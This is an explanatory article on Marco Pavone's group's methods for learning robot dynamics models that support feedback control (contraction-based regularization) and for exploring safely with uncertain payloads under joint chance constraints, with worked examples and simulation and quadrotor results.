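# Marco Pavone's work on learning dynamics models with stability and safe-exploration guarantees

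## Why can a robot with an accurate learned model still crash?

A robot that plans its own movements needs a dynamics model, which predicts how the robot's state will change given its current state and the control input. Engineers can derive the model from physics or fit it to recordings of the robot in motion. Fitting helps when the physics is hard to write down or changes from one job to the next, as when a robot picks up a load of unknown weight. But the fitted model can be wrong in a way that makes the controller built on it fail, and collecting the data can be dangerous because the robot sometimes has to move before anyone knows how it will respond.

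Marco Pavone, who directs the Autonomous Systems Laboratory at Stanford University, has worked on both dangers with his group. *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization* (Singh, Richards and colleagues, 2019) addresses the danger that arises when a robot uses a finished model. The aim is to learn, from a fixed set of recordings, a model that produces plans a feedback controller can follow. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) addresses the danger that arises during learning, when a robot is already operating with a poor model and needs to gather the missing data without leaving its safety limits.

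### Planned motion and feedback

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment. Singh and colleagues use a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, and its state has six entries: horizontal and vertical position, roll angle, velocity in two directions, and the rate of roll. The input u is whatever the controller can set directly, here the thrust of two motors. The true dynamics are ẋ = F(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. Singh and colleagues assume that F is unknown and fit an estimate, F̂, to triples of state, input and rate of change from observed motion.

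A planner then uses F̂ to compute a planned trajectory: states x\*(t) and inputs u\*(t) that would take the robot to its goal if F̂ were exact. In practice F̂ is never exact, so the robot also needs a tracking controller, a feedback rule k that compares the actual state with the planned one and corrects the input:

u(t) = u\*(t) + k(x\*(t), x(t)).

When Singh and colleagues replayed the planned inputs in simulation without the correction, the drone crashed every time. This is unsurprising because the fitting procedure only penalizes errors in the rate of change at each moment, and small errors of that kind add up over a flight.

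Feedback can only do its job if the system responds to it in the right way, and Singh and colleagues have an exact condition for this. A planned trajectory is exponentially stabilizable at rate λ if some tracking controller ensures that

‖x(t) − x\*(t)‖ ≤ C ‖x(0) − x\*(0)‖ e^(−λt).

The double bars measure the distance between two states. The left side is the tracking error at time t, the distance between the actual state x(t) and the planned state x\*(t). The right side is the initial error, ‖x(0) − x\*(0)‖, multiplied by a positive constant C and by e^(−λt), which shrinks over time. The rate λ must be positive, and a larger λ means faster recovery. If C is greater than 1, the error may grow at first before it shrinks. With C = 1 and λ = 0.5 per second, the bound on the error halves about every 1.4 seconds.

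A system is stabilizable in a region if every trajectory that stays inside the region satisfies the condition. The fitted model can be stabilizable in a region where the real robot is not, or vice versa.

### Small errors in the wrong place

The standard way to fit a model is ridge regression, which picks the parameters that minimize the squared prediction errors on the data plus a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The penalty, whose weight the engineer chooses, keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset.

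Nothing in that recipe concerns control. An invented example, much simpler than any robot, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the true system has one state and one input,

ẋ = 0.5x + 0.05u,

and the fitted model is ẋ = 0.5x. The two differ by 0.05u. If the recordings only contain inputs between −1 and 1, the prediction error never exceeds 0.05. At x = 1, where the state changes at a rate of about 0.5, that is an error of roughly a tenth at worst, and many engineers would accept it.

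But the input has dropped out of the fitted model, so any deviation from the planned trajectory doubles every 1.4 seconds whatever u is, and no feedback can stabilize the model. The true system is easy to stabilize near zero. The rule u = −20x gives ẋ = 0.5x − x = −0.5x, so the state returns to zero at rate 0.5. If the motor cannot go beyond |u| = 1, the robot can apply this rule only while |x| is at most 0.05. An engineer who designed a controller from the fitted model would find no reason to use the input, and the real system would drift away from the planned trajectory.

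A controller designed for a stabilizable model can still fail if the model is inaccurate. Suppose the invented fit were ẋ = 0.5x − 0.05u, with the wrong sign on the input. The rule u = 20x would stabilize this model, but applied to the true system it gives ẋ = 1.5x, so the state grows faster than it would with no control. Singh and colleagues therefore minimize prediction error and add stabilizability as a constraint on the model.

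Their drone simulations show the same problem in a less artificial setting. They fitted models to 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 noise-free data points, so measurement error cannot explain the failures. For each model, they planned flights to a stable hover from 120 starting positions between 4 and 12 metres from the goal. They then tracked each plan on the true dynamics, using a feedback controller computed from the learned model. With ridge regression and a modest penalty, some flights lost control when the model was fitted to only 100 or 250 points. With the main penalty set to zero, some flights were unstable even at 1,000 points.

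Singh and colleagues then checked whether they had simply picked a bad penalty. Engineers usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest prediction error on fresh data. On 2,000 new samples, that was a penalty of zero, which had produced unstable flights even with the largest dataset.

This is strong evidence against judging a model for control by its average prediction error, but it does not show that accuracy is unimportant. The fresh samples also came from demonstrations, so the score measures how well the model predicts in the kinds of states the demonstrations visited, and a planner can send the drone elsewhere. Prediction errors in those other states probably caused part of the failure, and the way the fitted model responds to feedback probably caused the rest, but the comparison does not separate the two. Singh and colleagues' remedy, CCM-R, uses the same data and model capacity.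 In their hardware tests, it kept a quadrotor in the air where the ridge model led to crashes.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can stabilize a quadrotor accurately using physics alone, without learning, and that learning only a correction to a physical model can work well when the correction is small. They chose the harder task of learning the full dynamics from scratch because they used the quadrotor as a stand-in for machines whose physical models are unavailable or too crude to be useful.

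### Safe at each step, or safe for the whole run

Another way to deal with an uncertain model is to track its uncertainty and plan with a safety margin. Singh and colleagues object that when the uncertainty is large, the margins can make the robot far too cautious. Lew and colleagues address this situation. Their leading example is a free-flyer, a small spacecraft robot that has to carry an unfamiliar payload past obstacles to a goal. At first, no plan may be safe for every payload the robot might be holding, so it has to learn more about the payload before making the trip. Their algorithm, SEELS, alternates between this exploration and trying to plan a safe route to the goal.

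They write the dynamics in discrete time steps:

x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t, ξ) + ε_t.

Here h is the part of the dynamics that engineers already know, and g is the part to learn. The symbol ξ stands for hidden properties, such as the payload's mass, that stay constant throughout an episode, and ε_t is a random disturbance that changes at each step. Because the disturbances are random and the hidden properties are unknown, it is often impossible to guarantee zero failures, so Lew and colleagues allow a small probability of failure, δ. The safety guarantee depends on which event δ applies to.

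Much earlier work used pointwise chance constraints. If X_i is the set of states that satisfy the i-th safety limit, such a constraint reads

P(x_t ∈ X_i) ≥ 1 − δ, separately for each limit i and each time t.

A joint chance constraint puts everything inside a single probability:

P(x_t ∈ X_i for all i and all t) ≥ 1 − δ.

A robot can satisfy the pointwise constraint with δ = 0.01 at every step and still fail on most runs. If it has a 1% risk of violating a single safety limit at each of 100 steps, and the risks are independent, its chance of finishing safely is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

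When a robot carries an unknown payload, the mass stays the same throughout the run, so misjudging it pushes every step off in the same direction. It is therefore wrong to assume that failures at different steps are independent. With a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 steps, the chance of a safe run could be anywhere from zero, if no run has more than one failure, to 99%, if all the failures fall on the same 1% of payloads. This range makes a pointwise constraint close to useless for judging whether the whole run will be safe.

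One fix is to divide the allowed failure probability among the steps. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so a limit of 0.01% per step keeps the robot safe over 100 steps with at least 99% probability. But this requires fixing the number of steps in advance, which is not possible when the robot must explore until it has learned enough. Lew and colleagues instead construct a confidence set, a set of model parameters that contains the true ones with high probability throughout learning, and plan motions that are safe for every parameter in the set. The robot can then fail only if the set does not contain the true parameters, so the bound on the failure probability does not grow with the number of steps.

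### The papers and Pavone's part in them

The work on stabilizable models came first. Singh, Sindhwani and colleagues defined stabilizability and used a fixed dataset in a 2018 workshop paper, *Learning Stabilizable Dynamical Systems via Control Contraction Metrics*, but tested the method only in simulation. A longer version, released as a preprint in August 2019 and published in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2020, added a fuller mathematical derivation and the hardware flights. An outline of the safe-exploration framework appeared at a workshop in 2019. It used pointwise constraints, evaluated approximately, and Lew and colleagues later judged its safety guarantees insufficient. Their version with the joint constraint appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2022.

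Sumeet Singh is first author of the stabilizability papers and Thomas Lew of the exploration paper. Pavone is the last-named, senior author of both lines of work. He is now vice president of autonomous systems and physical AI research at the chipmaker NVIDIA as well as a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford, according to NVIDIA's *Marco Pavone*, the company's profile page. (The laboratory's own page, Stanford Autonomous Systems Laboratory's *Prof. Marco Pavone*, gives his rank as associate professor.)

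Pavone's public remarks about safety concern autonomous vehicles and spacecraft in general, but they closely match the form of the 2022 problem. In a 2024 podcast, Stanford Engineering's *The future of autonomous vehicles*, he explained that engineers of safety-critical systems usually treat safety as a constraint rather than something to maximize. They set a limit on how often the system may fail, based on how bad a failure would be and how often the situation arises, and then look for a design that provably meets it. He added, "by provable, I don't mean necessarily theorem, but typically more statistical analysis." The papers with Singh and Lew both aim for stronger guarantees by proving theorems, but someone has to check the theorems' assumptions on the actual robot.

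Pavone wants such assurances for learned components so that robots can act safely and effectively in conditions that differ from those their designers anticipated, according to a newspaper interview quoted by AI4I, an Italian research institute whose scientific committee he heads. His approach has stayed fairly constant. An undated talk abstract says his group is trying to build safety assurances into systems with learned parts by adding structure from control theory and formal methods. *AI-based autonomy for aerospace systems*, his abstract for a 2026 control conference workshop, still describes learning as a supplement to model-based optimization and control, not a replacement for them.

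In the podcast, he also gave a practical reason for learning from little data. A company can collect driving data by sending cars out, but there is no data from landings on a moon of Jupiter.

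## How can a learned model be made fit for feedback control?

To add stabilizability to the fitting procedure, Singh and colleagues needed a test that a computer can apply to the model's equations, because designing a controller for every trajectory a planner might produce would take too long. They found one in contraction theory, which studies when a system's trajectories approach each other.

### Contraction

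Take a system without inputs, ẋ = f(x), and two of its trajectories that start very close together. The small gap δ between them changes at the rate δ̇ = (∂f/∂x)δ, where ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The squared length of the gap then changes at the rate

d/dt (δᵀδ) = 2 δᵀ(∂f/∂x)δ.

A system is contracting at rate λ > 0 if, at every state, the squared gap δᵀδ between nearby trajectories has a time derivative of at most −2λδᵀδ. The gap then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). The same holds for trajectories that start far apart. As the system carries forward a line joining their starting points, each short piece of the line shrinks at this rate, so the ends come together.

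With a single state, the condition is just that the slope of f never exceeds −λ. For ẋ = −x − x³, the slope is −1 − 3x², which is never above −1, so the system contracts at a rate of at least 1. Two trajectories that start 1 apart are at most e^(−2), or about 0.14, apart after 2 seconds, wherever they start.

Engineers more often prove stability with Lyapunov theory than with contraction theory. Lyapunov theory shows that a system converges to a chosen point, trajectory or set. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) stresses that in a contracting system, all trajectories converge to one another. That suits a learned model, because nobody knows at training time which trajectory the planner will choose.

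Even when all trajectories eventually converge, the ordinary distance between two of them can grow for a while. This happens in the invented system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, because a gap in x₂ opens a gap in x₁. If a gap in x₂ counts four times as much as a gap in x₁, the weighted distance shrinks from the start, at a rate of at least 0.5. A contraction metric M(x) generalizes this weighting. It is a positive definite matrix that may vary with the state, and it gives a small gap δ the squared length V = δᵀM(x)δ. In the example, M is diagonal with entries 1 and 16.

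The weighting loosens the bound on the tracking error when the error is measured in ordinary distance. If the eigenvalues of M always lie between α₁ and α₂, the constant C in the bound is √(α₂/α₁), which is 4 here.

### Control contraction metrics

A drone does not contract by itself, so the theory has to include the controller. Manchester and Slotine (2015), in *Control Contraction Metrics*, extended it to systems of the form

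ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u,

where each column of the input matrix B describes how one input pushes the state. M(x) is a control contraction metric (CCM) if, at every state and for every small gap δ, some correction to the input makes V shrink at rate 2λ. Its existence means that feedback can stabilize every trajectory of the system.

The metric also supplies the tracking controller. At each moment, the controller finds the shortest curve, as measured by M, between the planned and actual states, and picks an input correction that makes the curve's squared length fall at rate 2λ. Once it has the curve, this requirement is a single linear inequality in the correction, which is easy to solve.

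The correction δ_u enters the rate of change of V only through the term 2δᵀMBδ_u. Unless δᵀMB is zero, a strong enough correction makes V fall as fast as required. When δᵀMB is zero, no correction affects V, so M qualifies only if the error shrinks by itself in the directions the input cannot affect.

These directions depend on M, which is still unknown. Manchester and Slotine get around this by working with the inverse, W(x) = M(x)⁻¹, and the new variable η = Mδ. The critical directions are now those with ηᵀB = 0, which depend on B alone. The condition becomes

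B⊥ᵀ(−∂_f W + sym(∂f/∂x · W) + 2λW)B⊥ ≺ 0 at every state x.

The columns of B⊥ span the directions perpendicular to every column of B. The term ∂_f W is the rate at which W changes as the state moves along f, and sym(A) stands for A + Aᵀ. The sign ≺ 0 means that the matrix is negative definite, so multiplying it from both sides by any nonzero vector gives a negative number. A companion condition makes sure that a large input cannot itself stretch the error in these directions:

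B⊥ᵀ(∂_b W − sym(∂b/∂x · W))B⊥ = 0 for each column b of B.

When f and B are known, both conditions are linear in W, so finding W is a convex problem, and any local optimum is also a global one.

One of Manchester and Slotine's examples contains the scalar system from above:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − x₁³ + x₂², ẋ₂ = u.

The input acts only on x₂, so B⊥ selects x₁. With W equal to the identity matrix, the inequality reduces to −1 − 3x₁² + λ < 0, which holds everywhere for any λ below 1. The x₂² term drops out. An error in x₂ disturbs x₁, but the controller can remove that error directly.

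The condition also rules out one of the two faulty fits from the invented example in the previous section. The model ẋ = 0.5x has no working input, so its error would have to shrink without control. It fails because at x = 0 the left side of the inequality is (1 + 2λ)W(0), which is positive for every possible W. The model with the wrong sign on the input, ẋ = 0.5x − 0.05u, passes because its input can act on the only state variable, so only the prediction error counts against it.

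Manchester and Chaffey (2017) corrected the original theorem in *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"*. Their counterexample, ẋ = −x + x²u, meets the original condition, but its input has no effect at x = 0, so a system that starts there can never reach the trajectory that stays at x = 1 with u = 1. They proved that the theorem holds if the columns of B are linearly independent at every state. Singh and colleagues' assumption about B guarantees this.

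### Fitting the model and the metric together

CCM-R looks for three functions at once: the estimates f̂ and B̂, and a W that certifies them. Singh and colleagues minimize

Σᵢ ‖f̂(xᵢ) + B̂(xᵢ)uᵢ − ẋᵢ‖² + (w̄ − w̲) + penalties on the size of f̂, B̂ and W,

subject to the two conditions above and to w̲I ⪯ W(x) ⪯ w̄I at every state, which keeps the eigenvalues of W between w̲ and w̄. The sum is the usual regression loss. The term w̄ − w̲ favours metrics that do not weight some directions far more than others, because the tracking error under a bounded disturbance grows with the ratio w̄/w̲. The rate λ is a setting that the engineer chooses, and it was 0.1 in all the 2020 experiments. Making the optimizer raise λ as well would have pulled the model away from the data.

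The conditions are hard to enforce because there are infinitely many of them, one for each state in a continuous region. The inequality also contains products of the unknowns f̂ and W, so the joint problem is no longer convex.

The inequalities would have to hold at infinitely many states, so Singh and colleagues imposed them at a finite sample of states, with a small safety margin. They argue that the condition only has to hold near the demonstrated motions and that eigenvalues vary continuously between neighbouring states, though this leaves the model uncertified between the samples. Because the constraints involve only the state x, they can be imposed at states where no input or rate of change has been measured. A small set of flight recordings can therefore be combined with thousands of constraint points without collecting more data.

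A strict constraint would also distort the model if the real robot is not stabilizable everywhere in the region. Pavone and his coauthors therefore came to treat the condition as a regularizer. Like a ridge penalty, it influences the fit, but it favours models that are easy to control rather than models with small parameters.

The companion condition is an exact equality, so sampling does not work for it. Instead, they assumed that the bottom m rows of the input matrix, where m is the number of inputs, form an invertible block and that the rows above are zero. The equality then reduces to requiring that the upper-left block of W not depend on the last m entries of the state, which is easy to build into W. The planar drone fits the assumption exactly, since its two thrusts act directly only on the last two of its six state entries, one velocity and the roll rate. Many mechanical systems can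 be written in this form if the state contains momentum instead of velocity.

Under this assumption, B̂ disappears from the inequality. The optimization does not enforce that the block is invertible or that the learned inputs push in the right direction, so those properties have to come from the data.

Singh and colleagues derived the best possible f̂ and W within a broad class of smooth functions, but the number of parameters in that solution grows with the number of constraint points. To limit the number of parameters, they replaced that solution with a weighted sum of random features, which are sines and cosines of the state with randomly drawn frequencies. Training adjusts only the weights. For the drone, 48 random frequency vectors gave 96 features for each of the six components of f̂, or 576 weights in total.

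That left the products of f̂ and W. If either function is fixed, the inequality is linear in the other, so the algorithm alternates between them. Starting from W equal to the identity, each round has four steps:

1. Hold W fixed and refit f̂ and B̂. Solver variables called slacks allow the inequality to fail by a limited amount, at a cost.
2. For the new f̂, find a positive definite W quickly and record its worst violation. This gives the next step a limit that it can certainly meet.
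3. Hold f̂ and B̂ fixed and optimize W within that limit.
4. Check all the constraint points. Drop those that now hold with room to spare from the working set and add the worst violators.

The slacks matter because there is usually no initial model and metric that satisfy all the constraints. After the first round, the penalties apply to changes in the parameters, which keeps the solution from jumping as the working set changes. The algorithm ends when every violation is below a tolerance or the parameters stop changing.

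The drone simulation had 2,426 constraint points. The working set began with 250 and never reached 400, so each round took far less computation. With 100, 250 and 500 training points, the algorithm brought all violations below the tolerance. With 1,000, Singh and colleagues stopped it by hand after 12 rounds because the number of violations had stopped falling. They do not prove that the alternation converges.

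### The simulated drone

The training data came from simulated flights along random smooth paths, with a deliberately badly tuned controller standing in for an imperfect human demonstrator. Singh and colleagues fitted three models with the same features: the ridge model, the unregularized model, whose main penalty was zero, and a CCM-R model. They then flew all three from the same 120 starting states.

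For all three models, they used a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that linearizes the model along the plan and computes feedback gains from it. They did not use the controller that comes with the metric because the condition held only at sampled states. W therefore had no role in flight, so any difference in tracking comes from the learned dynamics. A second type of controller, which repeatedly re-optimizes the inputs over a short horizon, gave nearly identical results.

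The models' average prediction errors on 2,000 fresh samples were as follows.

| Training points | Unregularized | Ridge | CCM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.380 | 0.342 |
| 250 | 0.088 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.146 | 0.138 |

With 100 training points, the unregularized model predicted about five times better than the other two, yet many of its flights were unstable. The ridge and CCM-R models had similar prediction errors, but the drone tracked every plan with bounded error only when it used the CCM-R model. In one pair of flights that started at a bank angle of 40 degrees, with models trained on 250 points, the drone lost control with the ridge model and settled into its hover with the CCM-R model.

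With 100 training points, the errors on the training data were 0.125 for ridge and 0.012 for CCM-R. Ridge achieved its modest stability by fitting the data loosely, while CCM-R stayed close to the data and still gave plans that the controller could follow. The constraint therefore seems to remove bad models more selectively than a general preference for small parameters does.

In the 2018 workshop paper, Singh and colleagues reported that one of the 120 CCM-R flights at 100 points drifted away from its plan, without crashing. They also found that small changes to the ridge penalty made the ridge model drastically worse, while changes to CCM-R's own penalty hardly affected it. CCM-R's lower sensitivity is a practical advantage, but the ridge model's sensitivity leaves some doubt about the size of the performance gap between them. The 2020 paper shows flights for only two settings of the ridge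 penalty, zero and 0.0001, and CCM-R used 0.001. A ridge penalty chosen by test flights might have done better than either of the two settings shown.

### The quadrotor flights

The simulated drone was a favourable case because its true dynamics were already known to have a control contraction metric. Singh and colleagues then moved to a real quadrotor, whose dynamics were not known to have one and which was also affected by sensor noise and the air cushion near the ground. They learned a model only of its motion in a vertical plane. A separate controller, designed from known physics, kept the quadrotor in that plane, and the onboard autopilot converted the commanded thrust and roll rate into motor speeds.

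The data came from about two minutes of flight, in which the quadrotor flew six circles of 1 metre radius at three speeds and swooped twice towards the floor. A tracking controller based on a physical model of the quadrotor controlled it throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a robot could gather such data safely without that kind of controller. Singh and colleagues fitted ridge and CCM-R models to 150 and to 1,000 samples, this time with the same ordinary penalty for both methods, and used 3,100 constraint points for CCM-R.

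The test was a 30-second figure-eight course, quite unlike the training flights, with 10 seconds to accelerate, 10 for a full loop at speed and 10 to slow down. With the ridge model trained on 150 samples, the quadrotor went out of control as it entered the fast loop and hit the floor about 14 seconds into the flight, just as a human pilot took over. With the CCM-R model trained on the same samples, the quadrotor finished the course, grazing the floor once where the plan left only 15 centimetres of clearance.

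| Model | Period measured | RMS error (m) | Largest error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, 150 samples | First 14 s | 0.429 | 1.623 |
| CCM-R, 150 samples | First 14 s | 0.213 | 0.570 |
| Ridge, 1,000 samples | Whole course | 0.148 | 0.308 |
| CCM-R, 1,000 samples | Whole course | 0.165 | 0.446 |

RMS error is the square root of the average squared distance from the planned trajectory. The quadrotor crashed when using the 150-sample ridge model, and that model's RMS error includes the fall. The twofold difference in error between the methods is therefore less informative than the crash.

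With 1,000 samples, the two methods performed about equally well, with ridge slightly ahead on both measures. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. That is plausible, but readers cannot check it because the table gives one result per model and no spread across repeated flights. They report that the 150-sample ridge model crashed consistently, which suggests several attempts, but they don't say how many. Both 150-sample models were trained on the same 150 samples, and ridge might have done better with a different set.

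CCM-R therefore helps mainly when data are scarce. The simulation, with 120 flights per model, supports this, and the crash on hardware is consistent with it. Once there are enough samples to determine the dynamics, ordinary regression finds a model that a controller can work with anyway, and CCM-R's metrics and matrix inequalities add little. They also require a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues name the matrix inequalities as by far the largest hurdle to applying the method to robots with many more state variables.

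## How can a robot stay safe while it is still learning?

Singh and colleagues' quadrotor already had a working controller when it collected its training data. The free-flyer that Lew and colleagues study has less to start from, because it has only just grasped an unfamiliar payload.

In their simulations, the robot and payload have a combined mass of 25 to 60 kilograms, and the thrusters push with at most 0.15 newtons along each axis. The robot needs 3.3 metres to stop from the speed limit of 0.2 metres per second at the lowest mass, and 8 metres at the highest. A plan that is safe with a light payload can therefore lead to a collision when the payload is heavy.

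### A model that adapts in flight

The known part of the dynamics, h, treats the robot as a 35-kilogram body with its mass centred. A neural network supplies a correction for each entry i of the state:

x_{i,t+1} = h_i(x_t, u_t) + θ_iᵀφ_i(x_t, u_t) + ε_{i,t}.

Here φ_i(x, u) is a list of features, numbers that the network computes from the state and the input. The weights θ_i, the network's last layer, combine the features into a prediction. Each payload has its own weights. The free-flyer model has 32 features for each of six state entries, so the robot learns only 192 weights in flight.

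The features come from ALPACA, a method that Harrison, Sharma and Pavone introduced in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression* (2018). It is a form of meta-learning, which means training a model on many related systems so that it adapts quickly to a new one. *Control Adaptation via Meta-Learning Dynamics*, a companion workshop paper by Harrison, Sharma and colleagues, gives the example of a delivery quadcopter whose dynamics change when it picks up or drops a package.

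Before the robot flies, engineers simulate its motion with many payloads. For each payload, the training procedure uses the first part of a trajectory to update θ, then scores the updated model's predictions, including their estimated uncertainty, on the part that follows. Gradient descent then improves the features, the starting estimate θ̄₀ and the precision matrix Λ₀. A large entry on the diagonal of Λ₀ means the corresponding weight varied little between training payloads.

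In flight, the features stay fixed and the robot updates only θ, by Bayesian linear regression. This is last-layer adaptation. For one state entry, after t observed steps,

Λ_t = Λ₀ + Σ φ_s φ_sᵀ,

θ̄_t = Λ_t⁻¹(Λ₀θ̄₀ + Σ φ_s y_s),

where y_s is the part of the observed next state that h failed to predict. The estimate θ̄_t is the one ridge regression would give if its penalty pulled the weights towards θ̄₀ instead of zero, with a strength set by Λ₀.

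Other meta-learning methods adjust all the network's weights while the robot operates. They can fit a wider range of systems, but their optimization problem is not convex, which makes it hard to prove how well they adapt. The last-layer update has an exact solution and learns from very little data. In a test on sine waves of unknown height and phase, Harrison and colleagues found that one observation gave a good estimate almost everywhere. Without meta-training, the same kind of model also became more certain after each observation, but its predictions were wrong, so a planner that relied on it would leave too little safety margin.

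### Three assumptions

The safety guarantee depends on three assumptions. One is that the robot starts in an initial safe set, a region where a known controller can keep it indefinitely, whatever the payload and the disturbances. A simple feedback rule that holds the robot near a resting point could provide such a set.

For every possible payload, there must also be true weights θ\* for the features φ(x, u) such that θ\*ᵀφ(x, u) exactly equals the unknown part of the dynamics.

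Finally, the starting uncertainty must be wide enough. With probability at least 1 − δ_i, the true weights must satisfy

(θ\* − θ̄₀)ᵀΛ₀(θ\* − θ̄₀) ≤ σ²χ²_d(1 − δ_i).

The random disturbance must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and it must stay within known bounds. A chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom stays below χ²_d(1 − δ_i) with probability 1 − δ_i, where d is the number of features. Lew and colleagues set δ_i = δ/(2n), where δ is the allowed failure probability for the whole run and n is the number of state entries. Engineers can check the last two assumptions before deployment by testing the model's predictions on held-out data.

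### The confidence set

At time t, the confidence set contains every θ that satisfies

‖θ − θ̄_t‖_{Λ_t} ≤ β_t,

where ‖v‖_Λ means √(vᵀΛv) and

β_t = σ( √(2 log(√(det Λ_t / det Λ₀) / δ_i)) + √(χ²_d(1 − δ_i) · λ_max(Λ₀)/λ_min(Λ_t)) ).

The logarithm is natural, and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The set is an ellipsoid around the current estimate, narrowest in the directions where the robot has the most data.

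The two square roots bound two sources of error. If Φ is the matrix whose rows are the observed features and ε the list of disturbances, the error in the estimate is

θ̄_t − θ\* = Λ_t⁻¹Φᵀε − Λ_t⁻¹Λ₀(θ\* − θ̄₀).

The first term comes from disturbances in the data. The second comes from the error in the starting estimate, which the third assumption bounds.

Bounding the first term is harder because the robot chooses its inputs based on what it has observed, so later features depend on earlier disturbances. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári solved the same problem for algorithms that repeatedly choose an action and receive a noisy reward. They point out that several earlier authors mistakenly overlooked this dependence. Their bound accounts for it and holds for all time steps simultaneously.

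Each of the two bounds fails with probability at most δ/(2n). Over all n state entries, the probability that any confidence set ever excludes the true weights is therefore at most δ, as the joint chance constraint requires.

### An example with one unknown

Suppose an invented robot moves along a line according to

x⁺ = x + θu + ε,

where x⁺ is the next position, the input u lies between −1 and 1, and the disturbance ε averages zero and never exceeds 0.05 in size. The only feature is u. Take σ = 0.1, Λ₀ = 1 and δ_i = 0.05. Before the robot has any data,

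β₀ = 0.1(√(2 log 20) + √3.84) = 0.44,

so the confidence set reaches 0.44 to either side of the starting estimate. Each input of +1 or −1 adds 1 to Λ. After nine of them Λ₉ = 10, and

β₉ = 0.1(√(2 log(√10/0.05)) + √(3.84/10)) = 0.35.

The half-width of the set is now 0.35/√10, or 0.11.

Now suppose the robot plans five steps with u = 1. An error in θ pushes every step in the same direction, so before learning, the final position is uncertain by 5 × 0.44 + 5 × 0.05, or about ±2.5. Learning reduces this to about ±0.8. If the goal extends 1 to either side of its centre, the robot can't guarantee that it will stop inside until it has learned.

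The robot can learn this much without moving far from its starting point by alternating between u = +1 and u = −1, because Λ grows by u² whatever the sign of u.

The formula is also conservative at the start of the example. The third assumption alone would put θ within 0.20 of the starting estimate with 95% probability, but the confidence set is more than twice as wide because the formula also has to cover all later times. Lew and colleagues also found that their sets were most conservative early on. They added a penalty to the meta-training that favours features and priors with a smaller β. Another penalty makes the network's weight matrices closer to orthogonal, which helps the features represent a wider range of dynamics. With the penalty on β, the simulated free-flyer reached its goal sooner on average.

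### Exploring until the goal is safe

To turn uncertainty about θ into uncertainty about motion, the planner computes reachable sets. These contain every state the robot could be in at each planned time, over all weights in the confidence set and all allowed disturbances. In practice, the planner approximates them by sampling. SEELS then repeats four steps:

1. Look for a plan whose reachable sets avoid the obstacles, respect the state limits and end entirely inside the goal. Try several plan lengths, and if one works, carry out the plan and finish.
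2. If there is no such plan, look for exploratory plans that meet the same safety limits but end entirely inside the initial safe set. Choose the most informative one.
3. Carry out that plan and record the states and inputs.
4. Update θ̄ and Λ with the new data and return to step 1.

The measure of information for a single step is

½ Σ_i log(1 + φ_iᵀΛ_i⁻¹φ_i).

If the dynamics were known exactly, the robot's prediction of state entry i would have variance σ_i², from the disturbance alone. With uncertain weights, the variance is σ_i²(1 + φ_iᵀΛ_i⁻¹φ_i). Half the logarithm of the ratio of the second variance to the first is the expected information gain from observing the outcome.

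In the one-parameter example, a first input of 1 is worth ½ log 2, or 0.35, while an input of 0.1 is worth only 0.005. After nine inputs of ±1, another one is worth 0.05. The planner adds up these values along a trajectory without allowing for what the robot will learn on the way, so its total for the nine inputs would be 3.1, when their combined value is 1.15. Lew and colleagues accept this error because the simpler sum guided exploration well enough in their tests. The error can make exploration less efficient, but it does not affect safety, which depends only on the constraints.

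SEELS stops exploring as soon as it finds a safe plan to the goal. The more recent *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also requires exploratory plans to end in a safe set under all plausible dynamics, but it keeps exploring until the model reaches a chosen accuracy.

### Why the whole run is safe

The safety proof starts from the event that every confidence set contains the true weights, which has probability at least 1 − δ. The rest follows without any further use of probability:

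1. Because the features can represent the true dynamics and the disturbances are bounded, the robot's actual path stays inside the reachable sets.
2. The planner only accepts plans whose reachable sets satisfy all the safety limits, so the robot satisfies them too.
3. Each exploratory plan ends in the initial safe set, so the robot is back there when the next phase begins.
4. From there, at least one safe plan always exists, because the robot can apply the known controller for a single step and remain in the set.

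The argument then repeats for each later phase, and the bound on the failure probability stays at δ.

If the goal is unreachable, for example because an obstacle blocks the only route, the robot continues to explore around the initial safe set with the same guarantee. The proof that it reaches the goal also assumes that a safe plan to the goal eventually exists. Lew and colleagues do not prove that exploration will lead to such a plan, but in their experiments it did whenever the task was possible with perfect knowledge of the dynamics.

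### The simulated arm and free-flyer

In the first test, a simulated three-link arm had to swing about a quarter turn past two spherical obstacles. The masses and moments of inertia of its links were unknown. Lew and colleagues report one run with a light arm and one with a heavy arm. The light arm rose at first, because its links were lighter than those in the known model h. It reached the goal safely after a second exploratory movement, and the heavy arm also reached the goal safely. When the planner ignored uncertainty about the parameters, it classified a direct move as safe, and both arms violated their limits and missed the goal.

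Each link of the light arm had a mass of 1.85 kilograms. Lew and colleagues note that a lighter arm would have left the initial safe set within a second. The training data included links as light as 1.75 kilograms, so the first assumption did not hold for every arm in the training range.

The free-flyer simulations are more informative because they include 250 runs at each setting, with random payloads and four obstacle layouts. The robot applied its planned inputs without feedback, which made the simulations a harder test of the model. The following results are for the higher of two noise levels and use 2,500 samples to approximate the reachable sets.

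| Method | Mean number of explorations | Avoided obstacles | Kept state limits | Ended in goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEELS, δ = 0.1 | 2.4 | 92.4% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 90.0 ± 3.7% |
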